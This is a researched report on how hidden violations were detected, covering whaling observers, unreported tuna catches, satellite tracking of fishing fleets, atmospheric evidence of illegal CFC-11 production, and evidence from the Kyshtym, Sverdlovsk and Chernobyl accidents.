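In the mid-1950s, Norway proposed international observers for whaling fleets. The Soviet Union delayed the scheme for years, at one point insisting that only people from communist countries could observe its fleets. Under the final arrangement, Japanese observers sailed on Soviet ships and Soviet observers on Japanese ones.

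Large-scale illegal whaling then stopped, but some cheating continued. On the Soviet factory ship Sovetskaya Ukraina, crews recorded three small minke whales as two larger ones, so that the reported meat and oil matched the reported whales. Officers invited the observer to a cabin for food and vodka while illegal carcasses came aboard. Some observers were complicit. In Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought*, Clapham said that a Japanese observer would ask the crew "what's the score?" and they would answer "3-2".

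The observers were foreign but hardly independent, because they came from the Japanese whaling industry and Japan was buying whale meat from the Soviet fleets at the time. Even a determined observer had trouble, because one person cannot watch a deck 24 hours a day. Between 1976 and 1986, an American programme sent two observers to Japan's coastal stations. Its last supervisor complained that the industry misled them about when and where catches would arrive, and that they were lucky to see half of the landings in a season.

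### More tuna in the market than in the logbooks

Fish are eventually sold, and the sales leave records that whaling at sea did not. Southern bluefin tuna is an extreme case. It is one of the most expensive fish in the world, and most of the catch is eaten as sashimi in Japan, much of it sold whole at auctions that publish their volumes.

Australia, Japan and New Zealand began limiting their catches of southern bluefin tuna in the 1980s, and from 1989 the limits restricted the Japanese fleet. Concerns about unreported catches began within a couple of years. In December 1996 a surveillance flight spotted at least 50 tuna boats in an area that Japan had officially closed, and identified 40 of them as Japanese. *Considerations of the Implications of Large Unreported Catches of Southern Bluefin Tuna* (Polacheck and Davies, 2008) reports that Japan tightened some regulations afterwards, but that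 the international commission for the species (the CCSBT) did little to obtain independent figures.

In the late 1990s some scientists pointed out that the markets seemed to be selling more tuna than the quotas allowed. Those who first analysed the discrepancy withdrew their analysis because they had doubts about the market statistics. Australia raised the issue again in 2005, using material from its own fishing industry, and Japan agreed to an independent review.

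The review reported in 2006. It implied that about 178,000 tonnes had gone unreported between 1985 and 2005. From 1990 onwards the hidden catch was larger in total than everything Japan had reported. The full review is confidential, but Phillips and Begg (2009), in *Japanese market update 2009*, applied its method to later years for the Australian government and published the arithmetic. For 2006 it goes like this:

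1. Tokyo's wholesale market sold 6,722 tonnes of frozen southern bluefin.
2. Some of that was farmed (an assumed 6.48%), some had passed through more than one market and so appeared twice (6.7%), and 5% of the remainder was wild fish from abroad. Taking these away, along with a small amount of fresh fish, leaves 5,529 tonnes caught by Japanese boats.
3. The boats also sold fish directly to wholesalers and supermarkets. If this was 15% of their sales, the total rises to 6,505 tonnes.
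4. A second market, at Yaizu, adds 300 tonnes. The two markets together had handled about 79% of sales in 2005, so scaling up gives roughly 8,600 tonnes for the whole country.
5. Frozen tuna can sit in storage for up to two years. After converting to the weight of whole fish, adding exports and assigning the fish to the year of capture, the estimated catch for 2006 is 6,950 tonnes.

The fleet had reported 4,312 tonnes, which leaves 2,638 tonnes unexplained. The reviewers could not agree on how much double counting to assume, and their other assumption leaves 3,465 tonnes unexplained.

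The method depends on several rough percentages. In 2008 Japan said that imports and farmed fish now made up a larger share of sales, which would shrink the gap, but Phillips and Begg objected that Japan had provided little information to support this. The estimates for 2006 to 2008 are therefore too uncertain to prove that cheating continued. For the earlier period, the discrepancy was so large and lasted so long that plausible changes to the percentages seem unlikely to remove it, though its size in any single year is much less certain.

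Japan itself admitted to far less. In a 2006 report to the CCSBT, *Review of Japanese SBT Fisheries in the 2006 Fishing Season*, it said it had caught 1,790 tonnes more than its 6,065-tonne quota in 2005. Japan accepted a cut in its quota to 3,000 tonnes a year for five years, The Japan Times reported in *Tuna shortage to hit next year* (2006). It also introduced quotas for individual boats and tags for individual fish. The head of Australia's fisheries authority told a newspaper that Japanese fishers and foreign suppliers had taken up to three times the Japanese quota every year for 20 years, according to UPI's *Japan allegedly stole huge amount of tuna* (2006). Australia was competing for the same fish, and the commission ordered a parallel review of possible overcatching by Australian tuna farms.

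It is also not entirely certain whose boats caught the missing fish. The CCSBT's scientists have assumed that the Japanese fleet took a substantial share, and people in the Japanese industry have acknowledged unreported catches.

Observers had missed all of this. Polacheck and Davies compared observers' catch rates with those in the boats' logbooks and found no sign of under-reporting. But the observers sailed on boats that were fishing legally. At most 36% of the days on which the registered boats could have fished fell within the official season. The boats could have caught the missing tuna at other times, or in open areas where they recorded it as bigeye, a similar species that is hard to tell apart once gutted and frozen. Like Volkswagen's official tests, the observers' checks covered only conditions in which the regulated party complied.

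### Customs records as a second count

Where auctions do not publish their sales, customs records can sometimes be used to check reported catches instead. When Atlantic bluefin tuna from the Mediterranean is shipped to Japan and elsewhere, both the exporting and the importing country record the shipment. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Illegal Bluefin* (2012) describes a study by Antonius Gagern and colleagues that estimated catches between 2005 and 2011 from these records. They combined imports and exports quarter by quarter, chose one figure when the two disagreed, and converted the weight of fillets and loins into the weight of whole fish.

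Pew, which campaigns for tighter limits, cites such studies as evidence that real catches greatly exceeded the quotas. The Atlantic tuna commission nevertheless assumed that no recent fishing had been illegal and used only reported catches when it assessed the stock and set quotas. *The plunder of bluefin tuna*, an earlier report by the environmental group WWF, estimated catches for 2004 and 2005 using five separate approaches, one of which relied on trade data.

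Trade data are especially useful because customs officers in the importing country have no reason to protect a foreign skipper. Their main technical weakness is the conversion from product weight to the weight of the whole fish. If a kilogram of loin came from 1.5 kilograms of fish and the analyst assumes 2, the estimated catch will be a third too high. Trade data can also count re-exported fish twice, and they omit fish eaten in the country that caught it.

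### When the official figure is too high

Governments sometimes have reasons to exaggerate a catch. In *Systematic distortions in world fisheries catch trends* (2001), Reg Watson and Daniel Pauly built a statistical model that predicted how much fish each patch of ocean should yield from its depth, temperature, biological productivity and similar features. The waters off China stood out because China reported a catch of about 10 million tonnes for 1999, nearly twice what the model predicted.

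Watson and Pauly attributed the excess to officials who compiled the statistics and won promotion when production rose. The incentive resembles the Soviet one, but the Soviet Union kept its production figures secret and sent lower ones abroad. China sent its inflated figures to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), which compiles the world totals. China fishes so much that the error affected the global trend. Once Watson and Pauly corrected for it, the world's catch appeared to have been falling since the late 1980s instead of rising.

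A model like this can show that a figure is implausible, but not what the true figure is. The case against China's figures was fairly convincing because the gap between the reported and modelled figures was wide and the motive for misreporting was plain. A gap of 10% would have been weak evidence, since the model could easily have been wrong by that much.

### Filling in the blanks

Pauly later took on the opposite problem, catches that nobody had counted. He and Dirk Zeller led a project in which researchers reviewed each country's records. Official statistics often contain nothing for subsistence fishing, recreational fishing or fish thrown back dead, so these catches count as zero in the totals. The researchers replaced the zeros with estimates from local studies and other sources. In *Catch reconstructions reveal that global marine fisheries catches are higher than reported and declining*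 (2016), Pauly and Zeller estimated that the world catch peaked at 130 million tonnes in 1996. The FAO's figure for that year was 86 million.

The FAO's totals leave out discarded fish by design, and many governments had never tried to measure small-scale fishing, so most of this difference shouldn't be read as fraud. FAO staff led by Yimin Ye defended the organisation's statistics in a 2017 exchange with Pauly and Zeller in *Marine Policy*. The argument for reconstruction is that even a rough estimate is usually closer to the truth than zero. But the added tonnes rest on sparse local evidence that analysts have to extrapolate across decades and coastlines, which is a reason not to rely on them too heavily.

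Deliberate concealment is even harder to total. Poseidon's *Review of Studies Estimating IUU Fishing and the Methodologies Utilized* examined 44 studies of illegal, unreported and unregulated fishing. It found that local and regional estimates cannot be added up to a global one, because they overlap in some places, miss others and concentrate on industrial fleets.

### Tracking the ships

All of these methods start from fish or figures, but since the 2010s researchers have also been able to track the boats. Many large vessels carry a transponder for the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which broadcasts the ship's identity, position and speed by radio. AIS was designed to prevent collisions, but satellites can pick up the signals, which can help show when a boat is fishing because it moves differently than when it is travelling. However, a crew can switch the transponder off or never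 install one.

Satellites can find some of these "dark" vessels by radar or by their lights. Radar satellites send out radio pulses and record the echoes. A metal hull shows up as a bright point, even at night or through cloud. Other satellites detect the powerful lamps that squid boats use to attract their catch. Analysts then compare the detections with AIS signals from the same place and time to identify ships that are not broadcasting.

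Jaeyoon Park and colleagues, in *Illuminating dark fishing fleets in North Korea* (2020), combined these sources with high-resolution satellite photographs. They found more than 900 vessels of Chinese origin fishing in North Korean waters in 2017 and about 700 in 2018, although UN sanctions had banned such fishing since September 2017. Few of these vessels appeared in public tracking data.

The satellites detected the boats but not what was in their holds, so Park and colleagues estimated the catch by combining the boats' activity with assumed catch rates. Their estimate of more than 164,000 tonnes of squid over the two years is much less certain than the number of boats. Similarly, an image of a data centre is better evidence that it exists than of how much compute went into a particular model.

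Fernando Paolo and colleagues extended the radar method to coastal waters around the world in *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (2024). Using images from 2017 to 2021, they estimated that about three-quarters of industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking systems. Many probably operated legally, because some countries do not require AIS on fishing boats and others have boats report their positions privately to the government.

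Untracked boats are more worrying in coastal marine protected areas. In *Global patterns and drivers of untracked industrial fishing in coastal marine protected areas* (2025), Raphaël Seguin and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the industrial fishing vessels they detected in these areas were not publicly tracked. But many protected areas allow some kinds of fishing, so to identify a violation, an inspector would still need to know the local rules and what each boat had caught.

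## How did air measurements reveal banned CFC-11 production?

In 2018, scientists reported that global emissions of CFC-11, a gas that destroys ozone, had risen since 2012, although governments were reporting production close to zero. The scientists could estimate from air measurements how many tonnes escaped worldwide each year, but at first they had little idea where anyone was making the gas.

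Manufacturers used CFC-11 mainly to blow the bubbles in insulating foam. Once it escapes, it drifts up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks it apart and frees chlorine that attacks the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, banned production first in rich countries and then, by 2010, everywhere else. Each government reports its country's production to the treaty's secretariat. A secret CFC-11 factory is a kind of undeclared site, and it makes the national report false even if the officials who compiled it don't know the factory exists.

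### How to estimate emissions from the air

The method is called a mass balance. Emissions add to the amount of gas in the air and sunlight removes some of it, so:

emissions = change in the amount in the air + amount destroyed

The amount destroyed each year is roughly the amount in the air divided by the gas's average lifetime. Suppose the air holds 5,600 thousand tonnes of CFC-11, the lifetime is 52 years, and the total is falling by 50 thousand tonnes a year:

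amount destroyed = 5,600 ÷ 52 ≈ 108 thousand tonnes

emissions = −50 + 108 ≈ 58 thousand tonnes

With no emissions, the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere would fall by 108 thousand tonnes a year, or about 2%, which is the removal rate the Associated Press (2018) gives. If it falls more slowly, emissions are replacing part of what sunlight destroys.

The lifetime is the least certain number here and could plausibly be anywhere from 43 to 67 years. To see how much this matters, suppose that two years later the air holds 5,500 thousand tonnes and the annual fall has slowed from 50 thousand tonnes to 35 thousand.

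| Assumed lifetime | Emissions at first | Emissions two years later | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 years | 80.2 | 92.9 | 12.7 |
| 52 years | 57.7 | 70.8 | 13.1 |
| 67 years | 33.6 | 47.1 | 13.5 |

(All emissions are in thousands of tonnes a year.)

The estimated level of emissions more than doubles between the longest assumed lifetime and the shortest, but the estimated rise hardly changes, because the same error affects both years and mostly cancels out. A mass balance is therefore much better for detecting a change in emissions than for measuring their level. A factory that had kept making CFC-11 at a steady rate since before the ban would have been harder to notice, because its emissions could have been mistaken for leaks from old foam.

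### The slowdown after 2012

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) collects air about once a week at 12 remote sites, when the wind brings clean air, and also runs automatic instruments at some of them. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) used these measurements to show that the concentration of CFC-11 fell by a steady 0.85% a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 0.4% a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017.

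The researchers put these readings into a slightly fuller mass balance, with separate boxes for the lower atmosphere in each hemisphere and for the stratosphere. This gave emissions of about 54 thousand tonnes a year in 2002–2012 and 67 thousand in 2014–2016, a rise of 13 ± 5 thousand tonnes, or about a quarter (± here and below means one standard deviation). Countries had reported almost no production since 2006.

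Two other patterns in the data suggested new emissions. Most CFC-11 comes from the northern hemisphere and takes about a year to mix into the southern one, so the north always has slightly more of it. After 2012 that difference grew by half. The second pattern appeared in samples from the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, where a lot of air arrives from Asia in autumn. Autumn levels of two other industrial chemicals, HCFC-22 and dichloromethane, had risen and fallen together there since at least 2009. CFC-11 began to rise and fall with them only after 2012.

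### Could there be an innocent explanation?

Air that returns from the stratosphere has lost some of its CFC-11, so a change in circulation can alter surface readings even if emissions stay the same. Montzka and colleagues tested this with atmospheric models driven by observed weather. When they held emissions constant after 2012, the simulated concentration fell faster than the measured one, and the difference between the hemispheres did not grow. Circulation alone could not explain the readings, but it might have accounted for as much as half of the apparent rise in emissions.

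The other main possible explanation was leaks from old products. About 1.42 million tonnes of CFC-11 remained in foam and equipment in 2008. To explain the readings, the share that leaked each year would have had to double over 15 years. Demolishing old buildings releases the gas, but the researchers expected this to happen first in the rich countries that had used most of it in the 1970s, and American emissions fell between 2008 and 2014. Some chemical plants can also make CFC-11 by accident, though probably not much, and they would normally capture it.

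Other long-lived gases showed no comparable change, which made a general shift in the atmosphere a less likely explanation. These gases served as a control, as the BMW did in the California road tests. Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was probably making new CFC-11 without reporting it. Their argument was strong, but it relied on ruling out other explanations, and they had not identified any factory making the gas.

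### Tracing the gas to eastern China

Hawaii is too far from Asia for measurements there to show which country the gas came from. Stations at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma are much closer, and they measure the air often enough to record a spike when a polluted plume passes over. Researchers use weather data to work out where that air had been over the previous days, then look for the map of emissions that best reproduces all the spikes. They can learn little about the source from one plume, but several years of plumes carried on different winds can help them narrow it down.

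Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, found that eastern mainland China emitted 7 ± 3 thousand tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. This increase, most of which came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global rise in emissions. Air samples from Taiwan later gave a similar estimate, 7 ± 5 thousand tonnes, which supports the finding but would be weak evidence on its own.

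The remaining emissions could have come from almost anywhere the networks covered poorly, including other parts of China. The area the two stations could observe well contained only about 35% of the country's population. Rigby and colleagues found no significant increase elsewhere, but they could only check regions with suitable measurements.

### What the foam makers said

By then, investigators on the ground already had evidence that the gas was being used to make foam. *Blowing it* (2018), a report by the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency, came out two months after Montzka's paper and drew on conversations in which researchers posed as buyers. Eighteen factories in ten Chinese provinces admitted to using CFC-11. Producers and traders said that most Chinese foam companies used it too, because it was cheaper and made better foam. UPI (2018) reported that factory owners and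 operators knew it was illegal.

The admissions by individual companies are more convincing than the claim about the whole industry. Some of the companies also supplied foam samples, and independent laboratory tests found CFC-11 in them, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Montreal Protocol Must Adapt Fast to Crack Down on Illegal Ozone-Killer CFCs* (2018). The industry-wide claim is weaker because the group did not pick its 18 factories at random, and traders have an obvious reason to tell worried customers that everyone breaks the rule.

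According to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*, the 2019 study of air measurements could not determine which industry was responsible. The interviews filled that gap but gave no reliable estimate of the total. Together, the measurements and interviews make a much stronger case than either does alone, although the investigators probably would not have gone looking without the unexplained emissions.

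China inspected its industry in late 2018 and 2019, found some illegal production and closed several facilities. If the extra production began around 2012, confirmation took about six years. By 2016, Montzka had asked in conference talks whether the cause was emissions or a change in the atmosphere. Much of the delay came from collecting several years of readings and ruling out natural causes.

### The fall in emissions

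The same methods then showed emissions coming down. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, used data from NOAA and from a second, independent network, and corrected for changes in circulation. These were their estimates of average global emissions:

| Period | Thousand tonnes a year |
|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 |
| 2014–2018 | 69 |
| 2019 | 52 |

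Annual CFC-11 emissions fell by 18 ± 6 thousand tonnes between 2018 and 2019 alone. Atmospheric circulation had inflated the 2018 paper's estimate for 2014–2016, but by less than feared. In autumn 2019, CFC-11 at Mauna Loa no longer rose and fell with the other industrial gases. Measurements at the Korean and Japanese stations showed that eastern China's annual emissions had fallen by 10 ± 3 thousand tonnes, to about 5 thousand.

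Montzka and colleagues think enforcement in China and elsewhere probably caused the fall in CFC-11 emissions, but some producers may have stopped before the discovery was published in 2018. Eastern China had also been emitting more than expected of carbon tetrachloride, a raw material for CFC-11, and of CFC-12, which factories often make alongside it. Those emissions fell a year or two before CFC-11 emissions did, which suggests that production was already declining in 2017 or 2018. Publicity and inspections still probably helped to make the decline as steep as it was.

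This discovery came early enough to limit the damage, unlike the revelations about Soviet whaling. The 2021 paper estimates that illegal production up to 2019 will add less than 60 parts per trillion of chlorine to the atmosphere. If production had kept emissions at their 2002–2016 average, it would have added about 300 parts per trillion by 2100.

### Why it worked

Scientists could detect the production from far away because CFC-11 lasts for decades and mixes around the world, so a factory in Shandong eventually affects readings at the South Pole. They did not need China's permission to collect air in Hawaii, and the producers had no practical way to stop them. The ban also left few legitimate sources of CFC-11. Old foam should leak a little less each year, so a sustained rise in emissions was hard to explain without new production.

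The measurements also had to be very precise. An extra 13 thousand tonnes is only about 0.24% of the CFC-11 already in the air. NOAA could measure the global average to within 0.05% to 0.1%, which is equivalent to an uncertainty of 1.5 to 3 thousand tonnes in a year's emissions. It could also compare new readings with the trend from decades of earlier ones, which a monitoring programme begun in 2013, after suspicions arose, would have lacked.

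### What the air could not show

The treaty limits production, but the stations measure only the CFC-11 that escapes into the air, so by the definitions used here their readings are a physical trace of the regulated quantity, not a measurement of it. Most of the CFC-11 that goes into rigid foam can stay there for years. For example, if 40% escapes while factories make the gas and the foam, 20,000 tonnes of extra emissions imply 50,000 tonnes of production.

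Nobody knows the real percentage or exactly how fast emissions would have fallen without the cheating, so Montzka and colleagues put unreported production in 2013–2018 anywhere between 25 and 100 thousand tonnes a year. They estimate that it added 90 to 725 thousand tonnes to the CFC-11 stored in products, which will keep leaking out. Chinese inspectors found little production by comparison. They may have missed the main plants, or arrived after the operators had shut them down. The air data don't show which happened, or whether any officials knew.

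Scientists also could not identify a producer from air measurements of CFC-11, whereas nuclear inspectors can sometimes use isotopes to determine what process made a material. Even a regional estimate requires a station downwind. An article in The Conversation (2019) about the eastern China study called for more stations so that scientists could identify future violations faster.

Those gaps still matter for other gases. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China*, found that China's emissions of CFC-12, which the treaty also phased out by 2010, fell by 72% between 2016 and 2024. But researchers cannot attribute about three-quarters of global CFC-12 emissions to any country. Some of this is surely legal leakage from old equipment, but it is hard to say how much without regional data.

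Legal production makes the search harder too. The treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, on the assumption that only about 0.5% would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that emissions from these exempt uses are slowing the ozone layer's recovery. An unexpected rise in one of these gases could therefore come from leaks at a lawful plant, which was a much less plausible explanation for CFC-11.

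Governments discussed a similar discrepancy at the treaty's annual meeting in Kigali in November 2026. Measured emissions of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product of making HCFC-22, still do not match what countries report. The governments encouraged one another to share emissions estimates voluntarily and asked for more scientific analysis, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty. They also discussed new monitoring stations in poorly covered regions, particularly in the Global South, but could not agree on matters such as arrangements for host countries. For now, emissions from a secret producer in one of those regions might be detected in the global total, but no one would be able to tell which country they came from.

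## What did accidents reveal about secret Soviet sites?

The secret producers of CFC-11 released some of their gas every day, but other hidden activities give off little that foreigners can measure until there is an accident. In 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a secret plutonium plant near Kyshtym in the Urals. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and in 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Ukraine. The Soviet government hid all three accidents for as long as it could, which was almost 32 years for the Mayak explosion and less than three days for Chernobyl.

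| | Kyshtym | Sverdlovsk | Chernobyl |
|---|---|---|---|
| What escaped | 20 million curies of radioactive waste, 2 million of which left the site | Between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of anthrax spores | 50 million curies, by the Soviet count |
| Known reach | A trail 105 km long | Dead livestock up to 50 km away | Much of Europe |
| First report abroad | April 1958 | Early 1980 | 28 April 1986 |
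| Confirmation | June 1989 | 1992 (a disputed admission) or 1994 (a published study) | 28 April 1986 |
| Detection lag | Nearly 32 years | 13 or 15 years | Under three days |

(A curie is 37 billion radioactive decays per second.)

Only the Sverdlovsk laboratory was part of a programme that a treaty banned, the Soviet effort to develop biological weapons. No treaty at the time required the Soviet Union to report Mayak's plutonium or to warn its neighbours of a nuclear accident. The cases are still a fair test of how much an accident reveals when a state wants to hide it.

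### What the CIA knew about Kyshtym

Mayak's liquid waste was so radioactive that it heated itself, so the tanks needed constant cooling. In September 1957 the cooling on one tank failed and nobody noticed. The waste reached about 350°C and exploded, bursting a 160-ton concrete cover, according to Thomas Rabl's 2012 essay for the Environment & Society Portal. The explosion was chemical, not nuclear. Akleyev, Krestinina and colleagues (2017) put the total release at 20 million curies, of which 2 million spread beyond the site.

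After the accident, people nearby saw violet colours in the sky, which the regional press suggested might be polar lights. Within days, officials were ordering peasants to slaughter their animals and bury their crops. The authorities emptied and demolished more than 20 villages, home to over 11,000 people, without explaining why. *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster* (Soran and Stillman, 1982) traces the first foreign report to April 1958, when a Copenhagen newspaper linked a "catastrophic accident" to Soviet weapons tests. An Austrian paper reported an accident at an atomic plant the following year.

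Rabl writes that by 1960 the CIA had a clear picture of events from informants and aerial photographs. He thinks it kept quiet to protect the nuclear industry's image and to avoid questions about Hanford, the American plutonium plant. Kiarszys (2021), in *A Nuclear Generator of Clouds*, found abandoned villages and hundreds of square kilometres of empty land in the CIA's satellite photographs from the 1960s and early 1970s. In 1977 an American citizens' group obtained some of the agency's documents and accused it of nearly 20 years of silence, according to NZPA's *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster*.

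But the CIA probably understood the accident less well than Rabl suggests. *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident* (1978), an internal CIA memo from that October, refers to a reactor accident and calls a massive explosion in a waste store "a scientifically incredible event", so the agency still had the cause wrong 21 years after the explosion. Its nuclear advisers had proposed publishing an account to correct what they saw as exaggerated stories in the press. The memo advised against this because Americans were arguing about reactor safety and waste storage, and the CIA could be drawn into the dispute. This supports the charge that domestic politics helped to keep the agency silent in 1978, though it is not evidence of its motives in 1960.

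### How ecology papers gave the accident away

The exaggerated stories came mainly from Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet geneticist living in exile in England. In 1976 he mentioned the disaster in a *New Scientist* article about dissident scientists. He wrote that buried nuclear waste had erupted like a volcano, killing hundreds of people and contaminating probably more than a thousand square miles.

American scientists were sceptical. In a 1979 review in *Science*, quoted in *Soviet nuclear disasters* (2019), Stratton and colleagues called a steam explosion in a single tank "most improbable". Soviet officials told a visiting American team that they knew nothing of any such incident, according to a 1978 paper by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

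Lev Tumerman, a scientist who had emigrated to Israel, supported part of Medvedev's account. Around 1960 he had driven through the area and passed a sign telling drivers not to stop for the next 20 or 30 kilometres. He saw no fields, herds or people, only the chimneys of destroyed houses. Local people told him that a military nuclear plant near Kyshtym had exploded, but he kept their account separate from what he had seen himself.

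Medvedev looked for further evidence in Soviet scientific journals. The authorities had let ecologists publish research on the contaminated land, but only if they disguised it as "experimental" contamination in an unnamed place, according to a press clipping in the CIA's files. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government centre in Tennessee, then repeated his search. One of them, Stanley Auerbach, briefed American regulators in May 1979. In the transcript, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Another Perspective of the 1958 Soviet Nuclear Accident* (1979), he said the team had found at least 115 papers about essentially the same area. He gave several reasons to doubt that anyone had contaminated it on purpose:

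- The papers reported up to 3.4 millicuries of strontium-90 per square metre. One study plot measured 100 metres by 100, so at that level it would have held 34 curies, far more than ecologists would spread for an experiment.
- The ecologists had collected 21 contaminated deer. Deer roam widely, and a herd that can lose 21 animals to science needs a lot of land.
- Three contaminated bodies of water ranged from 4.5 to about 20 square kilometres.

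The isotope ratios in the papers also gave a clue about the source. Reactor fuel produces strontium-90 and caesium-137 in roughly equal amounts, but the Soviet samples contained more than 100 times as much strontium as caesium. Some chemical process had probably removed most of the caesium beforehand. Auerbach thought the ratios ruled out Medvedev's explanation that long-buried waste had simply vented.

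The next year, the team published *Analysis of the 1957-1958 Soviet Nuclear Accident* (Trabalka, Eyman and Auerbach, 1980), which concluded that an accident in the winter of 1957–58 "appears to have been confirmed". Their date was a few months off, which is impressive given that the papers they analysed never mentioned an accident.

Soran and Stillman, who worked at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, still disagreed in 1982. They accepted that the contaminated zone existed but blamed years of carelessness, including leaky reactors that drained into a small river, acid fumes from a tall chimney and waste left in open ponds. They were partly right, since Mayak had dumped waste in the river from 1949, making people downstream ill. They also suggested that ammonium nitrate in a dried-out pond might have exploded, which was fairly close to what had happened inside the tank. The contaminated land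 was consistent with either one big explosion or a decade of careless practice, and outsiders needed evidence from inside the plant to tell which.

The Soviet Union acknowledged the 1957 explosion on 16 June 1989, in a brief item from the state news agency Tass about a local debate over a new nuclear power station (Deseret News' *USSR admits '57 N-blast at weapons plant*). A deputy minister had said that a waste tank exploded, releasing 2 million curies of radioactivity and forcing more than 10,000 people to leave. The figure covered only the radioactivity that left the site, about a tenth of the total. Tass said that there had been no casualties and that the accident had been kept secret because it happened at a military plant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident*. Soviet specialists sent a detailed report to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)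 in July, according to ATOMICA (1998), a Japanese reference work on nuclear energy.

Exiles, not the explosion itself, brought Mayak to public attention, and the disguised papers let other scientists check part of what the exiles said. By this report's definitions, insiders exposed Kyshtym, with help from a physical trace.

### Why the tainted-meat story was believable

In April and May 1979, dozens of people in Sverdlovsk died of anthrax, a bacterial disease that mainly affects grazing animals. When the news reached the West the following year, American agencies said the victims had inhaled spores from a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat and contact with sick animals.

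It was a good cover story because much of it was true. Anthrax had circulated among animals in the region since before the 1917 revolution, and sheep and cattle south of the city had died of it that spring. In 1988 two Soviet doctors who had dealt with the outbreak presented detailed figures at meetings in the United States: 79 intestinal cases, 64 of them fatal, and 17 skin infections. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues recall in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) that four of them attended these meetings and found the doctors' case plausible, although they wanted more evidence.

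The length of the outbreak may also have made the story more convincing. People kept falling ill for almost six weeks, while the standard estimate of the incubation period for inhaled anthrax was two to six days. On that estimate, a single cloud of spores should have caused a much shorter outbreak, whereas people could have kept eating bad meat for weeks. But the estimate was based on very little human data, and experiments on monkeys showed that spores can survive in the lungs for many weeks before causing disease.

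### How one day's wind gave the laboratory away

Meselson and colleagues reached the city in June 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. The KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital records, so they reconstructed the outbreak from gravestones, autopsy notes, interviews with families and a government list of 68 dead whose relatives were due compensation. They removed three people from the list because their preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax, and added one unidentified man, for a total of 66 deaths. They also identified 11 survivors.

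This is close to the 64 deaths in the Soviet account, so officials seem to have lied about the cause but not much about the number. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* cites higher estimates, about 105 from witnesses and as many as a thousand from an article. Residents of an army base next to the laboratory knew of no deaths at the base that were missing from the list, but the researchers did no interviews inside the laboratory's own compound, where about 5,000 people lived.

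They found the source of the spores by combining four kinds of evidence:

1. They worked out where each patient had probably spent the daytime in the first week of April. Most workers went on the map at their workplaces, and pensioners and night workers at home. Of 66 patients with known addresses and workplaces, 57 fell in a narrow strip about 4 km long, which ran from the laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Three more lived in the strip.
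2. Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages farther south. All six lay along the same line, the farthest about 50 km from the laboratory.
3. Five patients lived and worked elsewhere but had attended military reserve classes at the army base inside the strip. Their classes began on Monday 2 April, and the first known patient fell ill on 4 April.
4. Records from the city's airport showed that, between those two dates, the wind blew along the line only on 2 April. It rarely blew that way during the rest of the month.

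Infected meat would not explain why the victims were people who had been downwind of a laboratory on one particular Monday. The cloud that leaked from the laboratory had infected both the people and the animals, but the Soviet account presented the infected animals as the cause of the human cases.

Meselson and colleagues estimated the size of the release from a pipe workshop 2.8 km downwind, where about 2% of the workers fell ill. If inhaling 8,000 spores kills half of people, and susceptibility varies widely, then inhaling about nine kills 2%. In their model of how the cloud spread, each worker inhaled a little over two of every billion spores released, so a dose of nine implies a release of about 4 billion spores, which weigh a few milligrams. Other assumptions about the lethal dose give a figure 150 times larger, or nearly a gram.

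Boris Yeltsin, the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, had already told a newspaper in May 1992 that the KGB admitted military work was to blame. But a Russian official in charge of disarmament soon cast doubt on this. Meselson called his team's study "definitive proof" (The Moscow Times' *Anthrax probe points to military lab*). That seems fair about the place and date, but the study could not establish what the laboratory had been doing or what went wrong. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former senior official in the weapons programme, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace an exhaust filter.

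Later genetic work is much weaker evidence that the anthrax escaped from the laboratory than the wind direction and the map of cases. Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016), in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, sequenced tissue that Russian pathologists had preserved from two victims. Only 1.2% of the DNA they read came from anthrax, but that covered 99% of its genome. The strain was closely related to a Russian vaccine strain and showed no sign of engineered drug resistance or other tampering. A laboratory could have grown such a strain, but a sheep could also have caught a similar one in a field.

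### Chernobyl's fallout reaches Sweden

The Chernobyl reactor exploded in the early hours of 26 April 1986. On the morning of 28 April, a radiation monitor sounded an alarm at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear power station about 1,100 km away. Staff suspected a leak at their own plant until they found that the contamination was coming from outdoors. Other places in Sweden soon reported high readings.

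The mixture of isotopes pointed to a damaged reactor rather than a bomb. Swedish experts used weather data to trace the air back and concluded that it had come from the western Soviet Union. Researchers later traced CFC-11 in the same way, but here one very large plume was enough. Swedish diplomats asked Moscow whether there had been an accident and learned nothing at first. That evening, Soviet television broadcast a statement of a few sentences admitting that there had been one.

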